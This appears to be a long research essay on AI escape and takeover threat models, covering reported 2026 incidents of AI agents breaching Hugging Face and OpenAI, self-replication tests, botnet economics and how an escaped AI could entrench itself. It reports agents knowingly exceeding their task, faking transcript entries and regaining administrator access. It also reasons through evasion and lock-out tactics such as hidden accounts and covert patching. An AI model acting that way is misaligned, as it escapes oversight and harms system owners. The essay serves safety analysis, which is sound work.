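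According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after gaining a foothold on one server, they had administrator access in several groups of machines. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives its length as six days, which is closer to the time the agents had spent on the message board.

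The operation had lost most of its strength before anyone knew who was behind it. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of these agents treated the lockout as a temporary fault and waited.

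OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. By then, agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving this family of models, but it found another version in use on 29 July.

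The incident was a breakout, because OpenAI could end it by stopping its own machines. To copy itself out of a company, an AI would probably need something like administrator control of research machines, though that control would not necessarily give it access to its own weights.

Some of what the agents built outlasted them. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents made a new one two days later. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier board was in use, so they may have learned the habit. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A group of agents can therefore keep its position for a while even if every member stops, provided later agents find what they left.

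The investigators saw most of what happened between 7 and 13 July, including an estimated 90 per cent or slightly more of the agents' activity on the board. The agreed scope excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. It had also cut off access to the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not query it.

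The record was also far too large for the three investigators to read in full. It held more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). To read them, the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever attacker they were reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries the attackers had faked. All the fakes found were obvious, small-scale tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

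### Other breakouts

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models have attacked real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which the models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Manx Radio.

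These were breakouts too, although the models did not have to get past a barrier. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This was an attempted break-in rather than an escape, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute says no harm resulted.

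The AI did not move to hardware its operators couldn't control in any of these cases. An earlier incident came closer to showing how an escaped AI might fund itself. In a December 2025 study mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

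### Assigned tasks in badly secured tests

Perhaps we can learn more from these incidents about careless testing than about AIs getting loose. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the tasks it had set them. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes the monitoring on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. The agents also stayed focused on the test. When the agent that had handed out so many assignments found no sign that Hugging Face's systems could help with it, the agent seemed to lose interest in them.

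However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. They expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Following instructions too eagerly does not fully explain this, because an agent that ruins its own task to benefit others is no longer simply trying to complete it. Clearer instructions might not have stopped them. When the UK institute replayed its own incident and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before.

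The incidents matter despite the bad security, because an AI needs only one badly secured test to get out. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, but its on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July it discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the software service and took the service offline. Two days later it resumed testing with some repairs in place. A less wealthy developer would probably not have done better. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

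The careless-testing explanation is more convincing when applied to survival. An agent trying to pass a test has no use for a copy that outlasts the test, and these agents had little reason to prepare for a shutdown. The incidents are therefore good evidence that current AIs can escape, but very little evidence about whether they could keep running afterward.

### Tests of self-replication

In 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, which tests self-replication through 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 groups, or in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted.

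For those scores, a model got ten attempts at each task. If it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, its chance on any single attempt is about 7 per cent. That may be enough for an AI that can fail unnoticed and try again, but not for one that a single mistake would expose.

UK AISI tested models on the separate parts of replication, but not on the whole process. The tests ran in a closed environment, with imitations of services such as cloud providers and payment processors where possible. A model must be able to do every essential part to replicate, but even then it may fail at the whole. If replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time, it completes all five about a third of the time. The models of 2025 could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves and copy out model weights that had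 simple protection. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet.

A year later Palisade Research, a security laboratory, tested the full sequence. An agent had to break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy a working AI model onto the machine, start it and hand the job to the new copy. Live Science reports that the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months, while the rate for OpenAI's rose from zero to 33 per cent.

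Palisade made the job easier by telling the agents to replicate and giving them vulnerable targets that already had suitable processors, as Live in the Future explains. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so a Claude agent in this test could only copy a different model. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which probably guards them far better than Palisade guarded its targets.

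An open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can download it, including the model itself. Another research team built an AI worm that runs on the machines it hijacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts its success rate for a full attack at about 37 per cent. In the threshold model, a worm with that success rate could still spread if it gets enough attempts. If each hijacked machine can attack three others before its owner shuts it down, it hijacks an average of 1.1 new machines, which puts R above 1.

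Anthropic studied self-replication on much weaker machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They based the warning on three experiments.

An ordinary worm fails on hardware its author did not plan for, but an AI can read the error messages and try something else. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) got a slightly smaller model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried.

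In another experiment they ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, each holding part of it. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article, says the boxes cost $55 each and had four gigabytes of memory. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. People divided up the model and installed it, so the experiment shows that such boxes can host a model but not that an AI could install itself on them.

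The third experiment tested the full copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete it. It reached all eight machines in four of its five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other. 量子位 also reports that passing notes about earlier problems from one generation of copies to the next raised the rate of successful installations from 45 to as much as 84 per cent. If that held outside the laboratory, R could rise as an outbreak grew, even if the captured hardware added little, because each new copy would start with notes from earlier ones.

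The software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had designed them to succeed, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Much of this is fair. Every imitation device had an open connection that required no login, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the devices were too small for it, and it spread a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge these limits and call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that they had removed some security steps.

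Breaking in may be the easier of the missing parts to supply, since other tests had already shown AIs doing it. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is also much better at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but a US government centre that tests AI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

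The harder part is fitting enough ability into a model small enough to run on the devices it captures. Zhou and Freeman say that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though the researchers call this a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index.

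### What it costs to stay alive

A conventional botnet needs very little from each machine. A hijacked television box can send spam or help flood a website with traffic while its owner watches a film, and if the owner unplugs it, the rest of the botnet keeps working. An AI needs far more from such machines, because it can't run without enough memory to hold its weights and enough processing power to use them.

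The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so any estimate has to assume one. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The table gives the minimum number of H100s needed to hold models of several sizes. It also gives the number of television boxes needed, assuming that number grows in proportion to model size from the figure in Anthropic's experiment.

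| Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100 chips | Television boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 15 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 | 70 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 | 580 |
| 3 trillion | 3,000 GB | 38 | 1,730 |

The second row matches what has been done in practice. Wizwand's *Autonomous Replication on target-1 citrusdrop*, a table of results from Palisade's study, lists a 122-billion-parameter model running on two H100s. In 2012, Sotala guessed that one copy of a digital mind would need about 29 hijacked computers. That guess is reasonably close for today's small models, but about twenty times too low for a trillion-parameter model running on TV boxes.

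A cluster of hundreds of boxes would also be very unreliable. If each box were online 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 boxes in the small cluster would be online together 86 per cent of the time, but all 580 in the large one only 0.3 per cent. The AI could keep spare copies of each slice on other boxes, but it would then need several times as many boxes.

Speed is an even greater obstacle. At 0.39 tokens a second, a cluster of 15 television boxes produces about 34,000 tokens a day and needs a month to produce a million. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens, so a single agent on such a cluster might need several months to do what one of OpenAI's agents did in a few days. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the transcripts include text that the agents only read, and a model can read faster than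 it writes. But a larger model spread over more boxes would be even slower.

A large botnet could make up for some of this by using more devices. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, a botnet that controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If all of them were as good as the boxes in the experiment, they could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. 量子位 estimates their combined speed at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 H100s. At the measured speed, the total would be 52,000, equal to about 26 H100s.

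Two million hijacked devices would thus do the work of a few servers in a data centre. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, 40 of them cost about $1 million a year. An AI that could steal that much money and get past a cloud provider's identity checks would have little reason to hijack television boxes, except that they are harder to switch off.

For some kinds of work, though, the copies' total output matters more than the speed of each one. Suppose the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face used three million tokens each, or 2.1 billion in total. A Kimwolf-sized botnet could produce that many in about 11 hours, although its copies would be much less capable than OpenAI's agents. It could search for weak points in 100,000 organisations at the same time, but no copy could react quickly when a defender started tracking it down. The botnet would be best at attacks that do not depend on speed,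 and it could continue them for years.

The objection is therefore strong against a frontier-size model running entirely on household devices, but weaker against a small one. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicating model to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. At an assumed three days per doubling, a cluster of 15 boxes would grow to two million in about seven weeks if nothing stopped it. As small models improve, the same devices could host more capable copies.

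A larger AI could run on a few data-centre servers and use hijacked household devices only to relay its traffic, try passwords and store spare pieces of its weights. GLM-5.2 worked roughly this way in Anthropic's test, directing the copying from its own server. Kurtzer had reason to say that this was not self-replication, but the arrangement could still help an escaped AI. Several newer chips have much more memory than an H100, so one well-equipped server could hold a trillion-parameter model. Many agents can also run on one set of weights at once, so the AI would not need another 13 chips for each one.

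An AI arranged like this would depend on the few servers that held it. The household devices would be easy to replace, but if the owners switched off those servers, nothing would direct the devices unless the AI had another complete copy elsewhere. Moving to a new server would also take time, since copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours.

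This also affects the snowballing in Dai's strategy. A computing centre with thousands of modern chips would make an AI much stronger, while a city's worth of ovens and television boxes would add almost nothing. Because the machines that are easiest to seize are the least useful for seizing more, an AI that wanted to snowball would have to take data-centre hardware early, from owners who pay for the electricity and expect to use the machines themselves.

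## Could it outrun detection and defenders who also have AI?

The owners of hacked machines will try to get them back. To keep growing, an escaped AI must keep its reproduction number, R, above 1, and R depends as much on how long the AI holds each machine as on how often it breaks into another. Computer worms, which long predate AI that can hack, provide the longest record of how intruders spread and how long they last.

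### Slammer spread faster than anyone could respond

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. For the earlier Code Red worm, doubling had taken about 37 minutes. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

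At first, each machine infected by Slammer infected about seven others a minute. Even if owners had disconnected each infected machine after an hour, it would have had time to infect about 420 others at that rate, so R began in the hundreds. Many network operators started to block the worm's traffic within an hour. This eased the load on the networks but didn't limit the spread, because Slammer had already reached nearly every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms had to be automatic.

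At its initial pace, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. It took about ten, because its traffic clogged the networks and a growing share of its attempts reached machines that were immune or already infected. The outbreak then stopped growing. A high R made it fast, but its size depended on how many owners of Microsoft's database software had not installed a patch released about six months earlier.

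Using unusual software gives less protection than it might seem to. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, even though so few would be much harder to find. A worm that started with a list of its targets could be faster still. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated one that reached 95 per cent of a million machines in about half a second.

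An AI could not copy itself nearly this fast. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the 26-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's television-box experiment would take about 35 minutes to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. But a small program under the AI's control could spread much faster than the AI itself, and defenders might not notice it in time. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if Slammer had gone quiet after ten minutes, just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

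### Conficker lasted for years after its author lost control

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly but lasted much longer. In early 2009, estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from 2 million to more than 10 million, according to the news report *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Conficker used a few weeks before the worm appeared, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009.

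The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how a volunteer coalition of companies and researchers contained the Conficker worm. Infected computers checked 250 internet addresses each day for new instructions, and the coalition registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 possible addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The coalition had less than three weeks to arrange help from more than 100 countries. It mostly succeeded, although the author had updated nearly a million machines.

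Coalition members thought their greatest success was denying Conficker's author control of the botnet and their greatest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Six years later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, still found nearly a million infected machines. They calculated that the number of infections in the median country fell by only 37 per cent a year, and they saw no evidence that national clean-up campaigns had helped. About 284,000 of the machines also carried a second botnet's software, according to The Register (2015). Conficker therefore did not reliably keep other intruders out, which the weaker AIs in Christiano's objection would have to do.

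A fall of 37 per cent a year is about 0.9 per cent a week. At that rate an infection lasts about two years on average, so the number of infected machines would stay steady if each one infected just one more in that time (R = 1). Conficker's numbers fell, so its R was below 1, yet it took many years to fade. Pushing an AI's R below 1 would stop its growth but might leave many machines under its control for a long time.

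Defenders would probably remove a hostile AI more quickly than they removed Conficker. Asghari and colleagues suggested that some internet providers had not thought the neutralised botnet dangerous enough to clean up. Conficker also sat mostly idle on the computers it infected, while an AI doing useful work would slow a computer down and use more electricity, which the owner might notice.

The coalition's method would work best against an AI that directed hijacked household devices from a few servers. It would work less well against complete copies of an AI, because each copy could decide for itself what to do. An AI might also change its methods within hours, while the coalition had to negotiate with organisations around the world.

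### What AI attackers could do by December 2026

Slammer only ever had one way in, and Conficker's author had to write each new version. An AI can look for new ways in by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack without human help.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

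A moderate gain in average progress thus made the difference between never finishing and sometimes finishing. Similarly, a hypothetical model that had to get 32 steps right in a row, with no second tries, would finish 3 per cent of the time if it succeeded at 90 per cent of steps and 52 per cent of the time if it succeeded at 98 per cent. Dai's argument depends on a similar effect at the scale of the internet.

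AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. The table combines run counts from The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (2026) with medians from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

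| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The results support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for hacking. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

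Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence of what share of the world's networks the model could break into.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI had intended. The network was small, and some of its usual protections were off. The test may have been harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and no real users or cloud services to get in through. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities.

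The most important condition for estimating R is that no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. The network's computers had only automatic protection, so the test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden or keep what they had taken.

A powerful AI may be worse at hiding than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85, but only 52 per cent in evading detection, up from 51. It also failed against fully hardened targets. These scores come from set exercises, so 52 per cent does not mean the model would evade a real security team half the time.

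An attacker's speed matters a great deal once somebody is watching. The table shows the chance that an attack of a given length finishes before defenders notice it, assuming they are equally likely to notice it in any hour.

| Average time to notice an intruder | 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 5.3 hours (fastest run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 78% | 91% | 97% |
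| One day | 17% | 53% | 80% |
| Four hours | Under 0.01% | 2% | 27% |

If AI helped defenders notice intruders in four hours instead of a day, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance at its median speed would fall from about even to 2 per cent. If the next model were three times as fast, its chance would be about 28 per cent, which would reverse about half of that drop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access well before the company locked them out.

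Captured household devices would be of little use for attacks of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, which one of Anthropic's television-box clusters could take up to six years to process.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for this purpose in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

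In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploiting flaws is mainly the attacker's job, while a defender has to find them first, so the model might have been more useful to an attacker than to the partners who received it. A seven-month gain is much smaller than the century-sized jumps that AI Impacts counted, but it is longer than the three months in the example given for the fourth position.

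Developers are fixing software flaws more often. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update.

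A software repair protects a computer only after its owner installs it, so attackers can exploit the flaw until then. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to check the code. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

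By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. Defenders seem to have won, at least in those first days. If website owners had been as slow to patch as Windows users were in 2008, three in ten would still have been exposed more than two months later.

Limiting access protects a site but disrupts service for its users. Moore and colleagues noted that operators could block Slammer with little disruption because almost nothing else used the same channel, whereas blocking a channel that everyone needed might have done more harm than the worm. Website owners could accept a few days of disruption in October, but they could not keep limiting access for months against an AI that kept finding new flaws.

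A more lasting defence is to prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. A simple program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. These proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many programs share. In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws it found.

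An attacker cannot get past a correct proof by being cleverer, so proofs are unusually valuable against an AI that keeps improving. But each proof covers only the property it states. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not protect against a stolen password. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the summer's incidents the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

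In that article, Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an AI change its live systems risks shutting down equipment that patients need, while an attacker whose AI breaks something can try elsewhere. Even a defender with better AI may respond more slowly because people have to approve the AI's actions.

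By September, attacks had not risen as fast as repairs. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers used cheap AI to exploit old mistakes faster and more persistently, so getting better at finding unknown flaws would not have stopped them.

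### Many unlike networks, and a few shared suppliers

*The agents that could take over the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several security specialists who quickly criticized Amodei's forecast of a botnet that could take over the entire internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called such a takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of plots if they never have to show how one step leads to the next.

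Variety does lower R. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of system, and an attacker able to break into all of them would have an R of 8. If the attacker picks targets at random and can break into only one kind, its R is 0.4. If it can break into three kinds, its R is 1.2. Slammer could only ever break into one kind. A model that does original security research could find ways into more, and it would not have to pick its targets at random. Variety is therefore a weaker obstacle to an AI than to a worm.

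Dhamani also thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means. It could mean infecting a few machines in every country, cutting half the world off from the internet for a day, or keeping control of 10,000 data-centre chips for six months despite efforts to remove the AI. Only the last would give an AI much chance of a decisive advantage, and it could do that without touching most of the internet. In that case, the security of a few dozen companies would matter much more than the variety of the world's routers and office computers.

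Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Much of the internet can depend on a single piece of software, such as PHP. Sabin also reports that researchers at a company called Calif used AI to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything. People can use the same app on many kinds of phones and networks.

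Shared suppliers also make R a less reliable guide to whether an outbreak will survive. Suppose each site an AI holds gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a supplier and reaching all 10,000 of its customers. Each site leads to ten more on average, so R is 10, but 999 sites in 1,000 lead to none. An outbreak that starts from one site therefore almost always dies out, whereas in the earlier threshold model an outbreak with the same R had a 90 per cent chance of survival. An AI that already held 700 sites would have about an even chance of breaking into at least one supplier, so a large, quiet botnet would be far more dangerous than a lone copy.

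The supplier can respond just as widely by sending the same repair to all 10,000 customers or cutting them off from the service. The AI may then lose most of what it gained in an afternoon. Whether Madduluri's route leads to lasting control depends on whether the AI can entrench itself in the customers' own networks before the supplier finds out.

### Is R above or below 1?

R varies across the internet. On neglected computers and household devices, removal is so slow that an AI small enough to run there might keep R above 1 even if it rarely spread. Ordinary botnets have survived on such machines for years. The best models can now break into company networks like Zero Energy cheaply and reliably when nobody is watching. But nobody has published how long they would last against a security team with its own AI, so R on those networks could be above or below 1.

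R is probably still below 1 for the data-centre hardware that Dai's strategy needs. The owners watch their machines closely and can switch them off, and GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The evidence for this estimate is thin, and it could go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded every time it tried.

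Researchers still need to measure how long an AI keeps a site while capable people and AIs try to remove it, and how many more sites it seizes in that time. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who is already inside. That will show more clearly how hard it is to break in, but measuring removal also requires active defenders and runs that continue after the attacker reaches its goal.

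If the number of new sites varies as it does in the simple threshold model, researchers doing such a study could usually distinguish an R of 0.8 from an R of 1.2 by following about 70 seized sites until the AI lost each one. Distinguishing 0.95 from 1.05 would take about 1,200 sites. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 70 attacks would use about $12,000 of computing, and the defenders' time would probably cost far more.

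## How far ahead would the first one be, and could it shut others out?

An AI that keeps R above 1 can continue to grow, but other AIs may soon escape too. If a second AI escapes a month later and spreads through the same networks, the first can stay ahead only by using that month to grow much larger or to make the networks harder to enter.

### From a head start to a lead

If two AIs start with the same number of machines and grow at the same rate, the first will have 2^(h/d) times as many machines as the second, where h is its head start and d is the time each AI takes to double its number of machines. If that number doubles every week, a month's head start is about 4.3 doublings, so the first AI has about 20 times as many machines as the second. If it doubles only every six months, the first AI has about 1.1 times as many.

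| Head start | Doubling every week | Doubling every month | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| One month | 20 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 8,000 times | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 67 million times | 64 times | 2 times |

If sites last a week on average in the threshold model, a month's head start gives the first AI about 2.4 times as many sites as an otherwise identical rival at R = 1.2, and more than 70 times as many at R = 2.

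The largest number in the table could not occur, because the supply of computers is limited. Suppose both AIs start with ten machines, can break into the same ten million, and cannot take machines from each other. If holdings double every week, the first AI could take all ten million in about 20 weeks. A second AI that starts a month late ends up with about 5 per cent of them, and one that starts six months late finds none free. If holdings double every six months instead, an AI that starts a month late still gets about 47 per cent.

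A limited supply of machines can even protect the leader from a faster follower. If the leader doubles its holdings every seven days, a follower that starts a month later and doubles every six days would need about six months to catch up. By then the follower's holdings would have multiplied more than a billion times, so the supply of machines would run out long before it caught up.

But owners will keep cleaning their machines. If a cleaned machine still has the old flaw, either AI can take it, and a slightly better AI will take slightly more than its share. If an AI keeps each machine for a week on average and the second AI's R is 10 per cent higher than the first's, the second can catch up from a 20-fold deficit in about seven months. A lead in machines is therefore temporary unless the first AI can keep the second out.

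### Closing the door behind it

In Dai's last step, the AI defends what it has taken. It must at least repair the weaknesses it used, or a second AI can enter the same way. Even that may not keep others out. Conficker blocked the flaw it had used to get in, yet many of the computers it infected also carried a second botnet's software.

Some weaknesses are awkward for an intruder to repair. If the AI got in with a stolen password, it can change the password to shut out anyone else who stole it, but this also locks out the owner, who will probably investigate. The AI also needs its own way back in, such as a hidden account, which a rival might find.

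The first AI is now in the defender's position in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and can repair only the flaws it has found. Suppose a widely used program has ten flaws that would let an intruder in, and the first AI repairs eight. If the second AI has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other two, it has a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would let it into every computer that runs the program. Repairs work better if the two AIs tend to find the same flaws, as they might if their developers trained them in similar ways.

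Repairs can also give the AI away. A security team that finds a repair nobody ordered knows it has an intruder. The team can compare the repaired program with the original to work out what the flaw was, then look for the same repair on other machines. If each repair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the AI, repairing 1,000 machines carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure and repairing 100,000 carries a 63 per cent risk. After a million repairs, exposure is almost certain. An AI could reduce the risk by repairing only the data-centre machines it most needs, but a rival could then grow on the rest.

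An easier method would be to report the flaw anonymously to the program's developer once the AI had the machines it wanted. Owners would then patch their machines themselves, which would stop rivals from using the flaw. This would work only if the AI had another way back into its machines and nobody investigated whether someone had already used the flaw.

The AI could also try to stop new rivals by sabotaging the companies that might build them. But it would have to reach developers in several countries, and it could do little about AIs that already exist in thousands of copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people can run downloaded copies of open-weight models on private systems that nobody monitors.

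### One dominant AI or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first powerful AI would defeat the second before it could protect itself. They describe the contest with four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time** runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to start planning an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time** is how long after the first AI the second begins its takeoff.
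- **Attack time** is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

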